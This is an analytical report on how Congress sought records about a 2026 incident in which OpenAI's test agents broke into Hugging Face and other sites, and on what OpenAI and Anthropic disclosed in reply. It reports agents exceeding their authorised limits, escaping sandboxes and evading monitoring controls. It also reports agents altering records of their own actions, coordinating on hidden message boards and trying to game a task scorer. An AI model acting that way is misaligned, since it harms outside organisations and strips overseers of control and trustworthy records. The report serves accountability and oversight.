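# Congressional oversight of AI safety incidents and the limits of redacted reports

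## The Hugging Face incident and who held the records

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents at the time. Members of the US Congress have since tried to establish what happened and what OpenAI knew beforehand. Such oversight depends on records, and most of them are on OpenAI's own systems. The public has a technical report by OpenAI and a report by outside investigators. OpenAI could remove almost anything from the investigators' report that was not already public.

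### Agents, transcripts and sandboxes

OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model becomes an agent when the developer gives it a task and runs it with tools. The agent issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues further commands, over many steps and sometimes for days. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's actions, the outputs of its tools and its written reasoning. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is its chain of thought, and a "raw" chain of thought is one that nobody has edited or summarised.

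Investigators want the chain of thought because a list of commands rarely shows what an agent was trying to do. One agent in the incident noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its assignment, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A server log would show the break-in, but not that the agent had recognized that it was exceeding its assignment.

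Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can try out potentially dangerous software without exposing outside systems, as Branch (2026) explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. The test in this case was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. An agent that gets out of a sandbox has caused a safety incident, an event in which a model acts beyond its authorisation, or its safeguards fail, with actual or possible harm.

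### From the first breach to the disclosure

The fullest chronology is in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. It begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that many of them shared. Over the following days, such notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say in that passage whom the team told.

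On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked the service out. After a second alert on 5 July, responders this time found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

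Representative Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that the company had let evaluations continue after each alert. This is accurate for the 27 June alert but slightly overstated for the one on 5 July, because Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused a number of evaluations before approving the restart two days later. The restart may still have come too soon.

Different groups within OpenAI knew different things about the message board. The company writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance. But OpenAI's responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month before that. Only internal tickets and messages could show where the information stopped being passed on.

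The new test runs began on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up another message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The attack itself began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also evaded controls and altered some records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

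Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When the agents got stuck on such tasks, they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged another ExploitGym run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that they had already been invalid for days, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline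 of the OpenAI accidental attack*. From that exchange, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were the likely attackers. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. It is unclear how soon OpenAI would have made the connection if Hugging Face had not kept its own records and acted on them.

### How large it was

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

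Sources differ on how many agents OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues write of "tens of thousands". Chris Painter, the president of METR, the research nonprofit that ran the outside investigation, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the number was about 10,000, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The figures may differ in scope, since the investigators' report covers several experiments and Liu's account of the testimony refers to one evaluation. About 12% of the agents reached the board if OpenAI launched 10,000, but the share was 6% or less if it launched 20,000 or more. The investigators note in a footnote to their passage on the launches that OpenAI redacted some quantitative details, so readers cannot settle the number from the report.

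Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported breaches by their own agents, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. There have probably been more cases than those disclosed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that developers may not always report the incidents they identify, and cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

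### From the logs to Congress

One company held most of the records of the incident, though they were never all in one place. The table lists the main ones, as Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI describe them.

| Record | Holder | What the holder let out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the July test runs | OpenAI | About 1,300 to the outside investigators; short excerpts to the public |
| The main message board, from 8 July | OpenAI | The raw entries to the outside investigators; excerpts to the public |
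| Message boards before 6 July | OpenAI | One transcript that mentions a board, to the outside investigators; a few dated events to the public |
| Alerts, and staff decisions about them | OpenAI | OpenAI's own summary |
| The internal research model | OpenAI | No access for the outside investigators |
| Activity on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | A technical timeline, in late July |

Hugging Face's records are the main check on OpenAI's account that OpenAI does not control. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, and Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the timeline Hugging Face published as extremely detailed. Such records can be used to test OpenAI's statements about what reached Hugging Face's servers and when, but they do not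 cover the alerts of June and early July, the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, or the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI told the outside investigators that its switch to a fresh copy of the shared service on 6 July wiped the messages on the board then in use. But the company also writes that it preserved the old service's storage on 5 July, and it quotes the note of 12 May word for word in its chronology. Both statements can be true if the messages survive in the preserved copy. Anyone requesting the older message boards' records from May and June would want to ask specifically about that copy.

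OpenAI's own inquiry was the first to use these records. Its staff conducted the inquiry with outside lawyers and experts hired to assist those lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which findings to publish. It released them in a first notice on 21 July, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and the technical report three weeks later.

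Three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates and controlled what data they received. They could not retrieve anything from its systems themselves, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI was fairly generous in response. The set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300 over three visits, and the investigators say this made their report much better. But the material they received concerned what the agents did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that their assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour, which is one of the main things Congress wants to know.

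The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty to be published in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Their public report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report, released the same day, to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the simultaneous release does not imply that they endorsed it.

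When Casar asked for the logs, OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing him to documents that were already public. It released no logs, so a member of Congress had roughly the same information as any newspaper reader. A Senate inquiry followed in September, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at its hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, did appear and told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He is surely right. But METR's knowledge of the transcripts also came through OpenAI, so although Painter was well informed, the hearing did not give senators independent access to the evidence.

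In practice, an outsider could not have started from the logs instead. The logs are on private systems, and Branch notes that frontier developers largely decide for themselves what information reaches outside researchers or government officials. A legislator's letter asking for records creates no legal duty to hand them over. Requesting a record is also difficult without knowing that it exists, and outsiders learned only in August that the message boards went back to May.

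Even a complete copy of the logs would be hard to review. The three investigators had six days to go through more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. This used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and OpenAI raised its usual speed limits so the investigators could finish. The investigators caught some of the agents' errors and expect that they missed others. A congressional committee that obtained the same files would need a similar amount of computing, and preferably a model from another developer to do the reading.

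## Requesting records: the congressional letters and the replies

Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six information requests about the incident between 31 July and 10 September 2026, and sent Anthropic two about breaches by its own models. Neither company had a legal duty to answer the requests. Each sent the House Democrats a written reply in August, but neither handed over its logs.

### Who asked for what

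Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote the first letter. In it, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they ask OpenAI only for a briefing and include no questions or date. Staff at a briefing can press on a vague answer immediately, and a company may say more in private than in a letter it expects the press to report. But outsiders have nothing to check afterwards. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever gave this briefing. Mother Jones reports only that the company delayed oversight conversations with House members.

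Ten days later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions, with 33 lettered sub-questions, and asked the company to publish its logs. On the same day he and 21 others sent Anthropic a similar letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) about three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

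Three senators followed in September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on the same day as Hawley (Blumenthal, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made his request a day later, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

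| Date | From | To | What they sought | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez | OpenAI | A briefing | None |
| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House Democrats | OpenAI | Answers to 23 questions; public release of the logs | 24 August |
| 10 August | Casar and 21 other House Democrats | Anthropic | Answers to 17 questions; public release of the logs | 24 August |
| 2 September | Casar | OpenAI | Full answers to the August questions; future findings | 15 September |
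| 2 September | Casar | Anthropic | The same, plus answers to new questions | 15 September |
| 9 September | Hawley | OpenAI | Answers to 16 questions; a wide range of internal documents | 1 October |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | OpenAI | Answers to 7 questions | 24 September |
| 10 September | Van Hollen | OpenAI | Access to safety information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |

Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give government specialists what they would need to assess its models, and did not ask for records for himself. The specialists could probably read technical logs better than committee staff, and they have more practice protecting them. But Congress would then learn only what the agencies chose to pass on. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried does not identify the agencies or the records, so it is unclear what would have satisfied him.

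Some legislators wrote to people other than the developers. Casar led a letter asking the Speaker of the House for open hearings with AI chief executives, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Five Senate Democrats wrote to the Trump administration on 3 August about its restrictions on access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that they asked, among other things, which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk. The answer would also help Congress look into incidents, because it can ask those agencies for whatever a developer has already given them.

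### Questions that are hard to evade

A reply is easiest to judge when the question calls for a number or a date. In question 13 of the August letter, Casar asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary. He specified that this included reaching a system without permission, obtaining credentials that OpenAI had not issued to the model, and disabling monitoring. He also asked how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. To answer adequately, OpenAI would have to give both numbers or admit that it keeps no count.

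Blumenthal made a similar request a month later, asking for a list and description of all incidents in which agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". A list is more useful than a number. But he set no period and did not define containment, and because of the word "and", OpenAI could leave out an agent that escaped but did nothing else. Hawley wanted every such incident since OpenAI's inception, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI could reasonably object to searching a decade of records, and a dispute about the burden can delay the whole answer. Casar's twelve-month period seems a better choice.

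Questions about dates can also be ambiguous. Casar asked when OpenAI first reached out to Hugging Face about the incident. That question has two truthful answers, because OpenAI first got in touch as a worried customer and then, three days later, as the owner of the agents. He also asked when "the agent" began the test and when it reached the internet. More than a thousand agents turned out to be involved, which Casar could not have known on 10 August, but a company could answer his question accurately by describing a single run. It would have been safer to ask for the first and last dates on which any agent did each thing.

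Casar asked OpenAI to identify each model by name and version, but a name helps only if outsiders can connect it to something. OpenAI calls the main model IM1, a label for a research model it kept in-house, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* explains, so nobody outside can look it up. Question 11 is better. In it, Casar asked what level OpenAI had assigned to each model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. He also asked who assigned the level and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. OpenAI should have had those facts on file, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure to supply them is more telling than a failure to answer a question about its opinions.

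The weakest questions are requests for assurances. In question 7, Casar asked whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guarantee the incident would not happen again. OpenAI could easily have said "yes", and nobody could have tested that answer until the next incident. A careful engineer would have had to say "no", since no one can guarantee that. Casar later complained, correctly, that OpenAI had not addressed the point, but Congress lost very little by not getting an answer.

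Legislators can often turn an assurance into a request for records. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI says automated alerts now page its researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legislator could ask how many alerts OpenAI has had since it adopted this rule, how many led to a pause and how long each pause took to begin. In June OpenAI's responders looked into an alert and let the run continue, so the figures would show whether practice has changed.

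Requests for documents are the hardest to satisfy with a written account, unless the requester offers to accept one instead. Casar asked for the models' reasoning traces "or" a detailed account of what they show, so OpenAI could point to the outside investigators' report, which contains such an account. Casar also asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly. Logs of a break-in may contain working attack methods, credentials and the victim's private data, which gave OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse, although it is unclear whether OpenAI relied on it. It would have been harder to refuse to give the logs to committee staff confidentially. "The logs" is also vague, since OpenAI holds transcripts, message-board entries, security alerts and staff tickets, and could produce some of these and claim to have complied.

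### Grading OpenAI's reply

According to Casar, OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. The Next Web dates the reply to 2 September, but that is the date of Casar's response to it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI provided some of the logs. Casar and The Next Web say it released none, and Casar is the better authority because he received the reply.

OpenAI cited its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the outside investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog instead of providing logs. It also told Casar that its engineers were building automated shutdown for severe cases, which its own report had already described. Citing a public document can be a good answer if the document contains the requested fact. Readers can check a reply by looking for the fact each sub-question requests, regardless of how many documents the company cites.

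Casar lists nine items as unanswered. The table is based on his list, so the sorting is largely his. Because he had an interest in finding gaps, the table gives OpenAI partial credit where his wording or OpenAI's public account shows that the company supplied something. The first two rows are not on his list and have answers in the public reports.

| Request | What OpenAI supplied or pointed to | Grade |
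|---|---|---|
| When agents reached the internet and Hugging Face, and when OpenAI found out (questions 1c to 1e) | Dates in its technical report | Answered |
| What the agents were trying to achieve (12) | The outside investigators' explanation | Answered |
| How often models reached the internet without permission (4) | A footnote acknowledging "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", with no count | Partly answered |
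| The task prompt and scoring incentives (12d) | Descriptions, but not the texts | Partly answered |
| What data the agents accessed, kept or exposed (1h) | Some of what they took, but not where it went | Partly answered |
| Steps to prevent a repetition (7) | Plans for monitoring and shutdown; nothing on a guarantee or on self-improving AI | Partly answered |
| Earlier tests in which monitoring was reportedly disconnected (8d) | Neither confirmation nor denial | Unanswered |
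| The models' risk classification (11) | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Boundary violations in the past year, and how many OpenAI disclosed (13) | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Whether OpenAI has found every unauthorised action, and how it knows (18b) | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Whether OpenAI shared information with law enforcement or agencies (21b) | No agency named | Unanswered |

Fourteen of the 23 questions do not appear on Casar's list. He introduces the list with "These include", so their absence doesn't mean he was satisfied. OpenAI has publicly addressed some of the fourteen. For example, Casar asked whether agents had left notes for later agents, and OpenAI's report quotes one such note.

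OpenAI was most forthcoming about what the agents did during this incident. The gaps mostly concern the company's own decisions and how often similar incidents have happened elsewhere. OpenAI may have left these out deliberately, since Blumenthal writes that the break-ins could be considered a federal crime, and lawyers would probably discourage the company from volunteering what it knew. OpenAI also may not have finished counting similar incidents. Casar had tried to cover that possibility by asking, in his last question, what OpenAI still did not know.

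On law enforcement agencies, Casar writes that the reply "names none". This silence may mean that OpenAI told no agency, or that it told one and preferred not to say so. A follow-up should ask OpenAI to say "none" if that is the truth, and to give its reason if it is refusing to answer. The requester can negotiate over a stated reason, for example by agreeing to read a sensitive document without taking a copy.

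OpenAI says it has already given a full account. A spokesperson said the company had carried out "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report on what happened, what it learned and how it was strengthening its practices (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The claim has some merit, because the report contains embarrassing facts that no outsider knew, such as the internal team's observation of a message board in late May, and legislators have drawn many of their later questions from it. But the report covers only one incident, so it doesn't answer the question of how many there have been.

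By early September the most useful questions were ones that Casar could not have written in August. The Next Web suggests asking why evaluations restarted in July, who authorised the restart and where the late-May observation went. Casar's follow-up to OpenAI mentions the earlier warnings but mainly repeats his August questions. A better second letter would have asked for particular records:

- The tickets and messages in which staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert and approved the July restart, with the name of whoever approved each decision.
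- Whatever the internal team wrote about the message board in late May, and a list of the people who received it.
- The exact task prompt and scoring instructions for the July runs.
- Any existing tally of unauthorised actions by models in the past year, or a statement that OpenAI keeps none.

Hawley asked for explanations of the decisions to continue testing and requested communications and incident records, according to MeriTalk (2026).

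### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic met the deadline of 24 August, but Casar (2026) called its reply insufficient and said it did not fully answer most of his questions. In the passages he quotes or summarises, however, Anthropic acknowledged that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. It began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and the dates support his suspicion.

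Anthropic also reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Casar pointed out that Anthropic didn't make clear what period, models or types of test this covered, so a reader can't tell whether the company checked nearly all of its runs or a small fraction. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anyone who asks how many runs a company checked should also ask how many it ran in total and how it chose which ones to check.

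Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, in which the fault lies in the model's own dispositions, on the grounds that the models had wrongly believed the internet was simulated. In question 16 of their August letter to the company, the House Democrats noted that the published evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had run any other kind of analysis, such as repeating the runs under changed conditions.

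Anthropic described follow-up experiments in its reply, but Casar writes that it gave very little information on the results. The House Democrats had asked only whether Anthropic did such work, not for the results. In his September letter, Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a full report and give a date for it. He asked that the report include a complete timeline, the results of those experiments and the findings of a planned METR review.

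Casar also used OpenAI's disclosures to improve his questions to Anthropic. Since an OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in May, he asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. These are good questions because they can be answered with names, dates and files. Somewhat oddly, he did not ask OpenAI at the same time who had received its team's warning.

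Casar expects too much from the logs on one point. Anthropic told him that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior", and he objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. But the logs would show what the models did without those safeguards. Someone would have to repeat the tests with the safeguards on to check Anthropic's claim, so a request for the results of such tests would be more useful.

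Neither company said how many times its models had acted outside their boundaries in the past year. Perhaps neither keeps a count, or the numbers might be large or depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Casar's letters don't provide enough information to tell which explanation is right. Casar should begin the next letter by asking whether a count exists, since it would be useful to know even if the answer is no.

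### Questions about the outside investigators

OpenAI's reply to Casar relied partly on the work of METR and Redwood Research, and the senators wanted to know how freely the two groups had been able to work. Hawley objected that the investigators "did not have any ability to query" the internal model behind most of the attack activity, MeriTalk reports. He asked why their access to some records and models was limited, and requested the agreements that governed their work.

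The request for the agreements is probably the best of these. A signed agreement has a date and fixed wording, and both OpenAI and the investigators should have a copy. It would probably show who set the limits on the investigation and what OpenAI could remove from the report. It might also show whether the investigators are free to discuss the missing parts with Congress. If OpenAI had no written agreement with them, that would also be important to know.

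Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access, why it gave them data on only a limited period, and whether it had denied any of their requests. He also asked whether they had unrestricted access to the prompt and orchestration logs for the entire time the agents were active. These logs record what OpenAI told the agents to do and how it launched and managed them. The question about denied requests is well chosen because the investigators also know the answer and could contradict a false one. The answer may reflect fairly well on OpenAI, given how much it handed over on request, and the scope of the investigation may have been a bigger obstacle than any refusal.

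Blumenthal's question about the period is less well founded. Citing The New York Times, he writes that OpenAI allowed data on only one week. But Casar gives the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, and MeriTalk reports that the investigators looked primarily at 7 to 13 July. Casar's and MeriTalk's accounts are compatible if the investigators could examine the whole period but concentrated on the last week. Still, OpenAI could answer Blumenthal by correcting the dates without explaining the limit. He could more safely have quoted the investigators' own description of their scope and asked who had chosen it.

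Hawley wrote that OpenAI "redacted many important details", but it is unclear which report he meant. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* applies this to OpenAI's own report. The longer quotation in MeriTalk refers to details of the internal model, "among other things", and directly follows his remarks about the investigators, so he may have meant their report. The difference affects what to request. If OpenAI removed details from the investigators' report, a requester can ask for the fuller, private report they gave to OpenAI, but would have to guess what OpenAI left out of its own report. Neither Casar nor Blumenthal asked for the private report, though Hawley's request for incident records may be broad enough to include it.

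Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI reported the breaches to its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, and whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The committee's minutes, if it keeps them, could show when people above OpenAI's incident-response leaders learned of the breaches.

ABC News reports that OpenAI answered the senators' inquiries in public with the same statement about its extensive investigation and detailed report. It is unclear whether it sent any of them a fuller reply. Press coverage of the three requests dates from around 10 September, before Hawley's and Blumenthal's deadlines. The Next Web remarks that such letters often produce documents that contain no answers.

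Neither Casar nor Blumenthal asked OpenAI to preserve its records while it decided how to respond. The Next Web reports that fifteen states did. A legislator should include a preservation request in the first letter, before sending questions about what the records contain. OpenAI says it had wiped one message board before anyone in Congress wrote to the company.

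## Checking a developer's account against later findings

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI gave the public at least six accounts of what its agents had done without authorisation, and each new account contained facts missing from the previous one. This doesn't show that the earlier accounts were dishonest. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that silent changes would be a sign of a reporting failure, but dated corrections are not. That seems too generous, because a company can also put a new date on a fact it already knew. Checking for this requires comparing the date a fact was published with the earliest date on which anyone at the company knew it.

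### OpenAI's successive accounts

| Account | New facts | Could OpenAI have published them earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July, first notice | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Barely; it made the connection on 20 July |
| 28 July, update | One of the two models was a research prototype; agents had used accounts on four other services | Yes for the prototype; unclear for the accounts |
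| 5 August, Black Hat talk | The agents' message board | Yes; responders were dismantling it on 20 July |
| 26 August, technical report | Agent activity since April; how staff handled the early alerts; details of an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Yes for the alerts and the attack; unclear for some of the spring activity |
| 16 September, six case reports | Other misbehaviour, some of it from October 2025 | Probably |
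| 25 September, blog post and statements | Notices to dozens of organisations; activity on US government websites | Unclear |

OpenAI (2026) called its findings of 21 July preliminary, which was reasonable after one day. In a statement that Fortune (2026) carried on 24 July, it promised a technical report after a thorough review. But the first notice was misleading on one point. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert its team picked up on 19 July actually came from a later test run, and OpenAI connected it to the break-in only by comparing credentials with Hugging Face. A reader in July could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack itself.

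The message board is a clearer omission. OpenAI writes in its technical report that, in the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories used for message-board communication. The next day's notice did not mention that the agents had been communicating. Fortune reports that OpenAI first disclosed the board in its Black Hat talk, 16 days after the cleanup.

On 28 July OpenAI corrected its description of the main model from "pre-release" to a prototype that it had never intended to release. It must have known this a week earlier, so the first wording was probably careless. The four accounts on other services seem more likely to be new findings from the review, since OpenAI wrote that it was still finding such cases. But the update left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which were by then more than three weeks old.

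In the update, OpenAI also assured readers that no model planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". A month later, it disclosed that agents running on a different internal model had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and that this model came from the same family as Astra, its next product. The two statements are consistent, because the second attack was not on Hugging Face and OpenAI describes the model as distinct from Astra. Still, the July wording would not have helped a reader find out whether the next product was related to a model that had behaved badly.

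OpenAI was much more candid in the technical report, conceding that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also disclosed that an agent had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, two months before the break-in, and that other agents did the same on 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July incident. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered either episode. The July update had mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", but that phrase may not have covered the 13 May case, which happened in training.

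A later correction to a developer's account doesn't always mean the developer left something out. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the agents were looking for test solutions. Nobody could have established the agents' aim in a day, and the outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six other cases in which models had acted against their instructions or constraints, for example by hiding mistakes or uploading files without permission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited to put several cases into one report. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor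 investigation within twelve. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A break-in at another organisation would almost certainly count as complex, so the new deadlines would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident.

### What surfaced by other routes

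Researchers led by the Nightingale collective, an AI safety group, published evidence on 4 September that agents had turned DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, into a message board where they shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reports more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The totals may differ because one counts edits and the other counts messages.

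The evidence for OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial at first. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns, which TechSpot lists among the researchers' evidence, are stronger evidence. OpenAI settled the matter on 5 September, when it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

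There is weaker evidence that OpenAI's agents used the other websites that volunteers found in the following days. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations and attributes the use of more than ten further sites to OpenAI's agents, but adds that this did not amount to hacking. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company. A legislator who cites these sites should describe their link to OpenAI as suspected.

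The Australian case is better established. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said it did not appear to have compromised personal information. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI acknowledged the hack and said it happened while the company was evaluating its models.

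OpenAI also confirmed that agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials and no access to non-public SEC information. Those denials concern only the SEC. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, citing The Washington Post, reports that an agent used exposed login credentials to get Census data. OpenAI accepts that the agent should not have done so, but says the data was not sensitive. Even so, the phrase "accessed publicly available information" understates what the agent did, because it leaves out the use of someone else's credentials.

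Transluce, an AI research lab, searched public web archives and found failed hacking attempts on a US Education Department website and on Canada's national archives. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) also describe aggressive probing of other sites, including those of the White House and the Justice Department. They found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. Transluce says the agents in the Education Department case appear to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI is investigating. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity to OpenAI, so that activity doesn't belong in a count of what OpenAI failed to disclose.

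### Working out the delays

The bracketed numbers in the table are the days since each event. "At the latest" means the fact was public by that date, though part of it may have come out sooner.

| Event | Date | OpenAI staff knew | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9), though it already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face (5); 21 July by OpenAI (10) |
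| First message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May (14) | None outside OpenAI | 26 August at the latest (106) |
| Agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service | 26 June | Alert on 27 June (1); takeover found on 5 July (9) | None outside OpenAI | 26 August at the latest (61) |
| Use of an exposed Hugging Face credential | 13 May | Unknown | Unknown | 26 August at the latest (105) |
| German wiki | 11 May | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September by researchers (116); 5 September by OpenAI (117) |
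| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September (84) | Week of 21 September (95 to 99) |
| SEC and Census websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September |

The Medicare entry calls for caution because CPO Magazine dates the notice to the Australian government only to September, which on its own would mean a delay of at least 75 days. The wiki figures count from the first test edits, but Willison puts the bulk of the activity in the week from 16 June. Counting from 16 June instead gives 80 days to publication.

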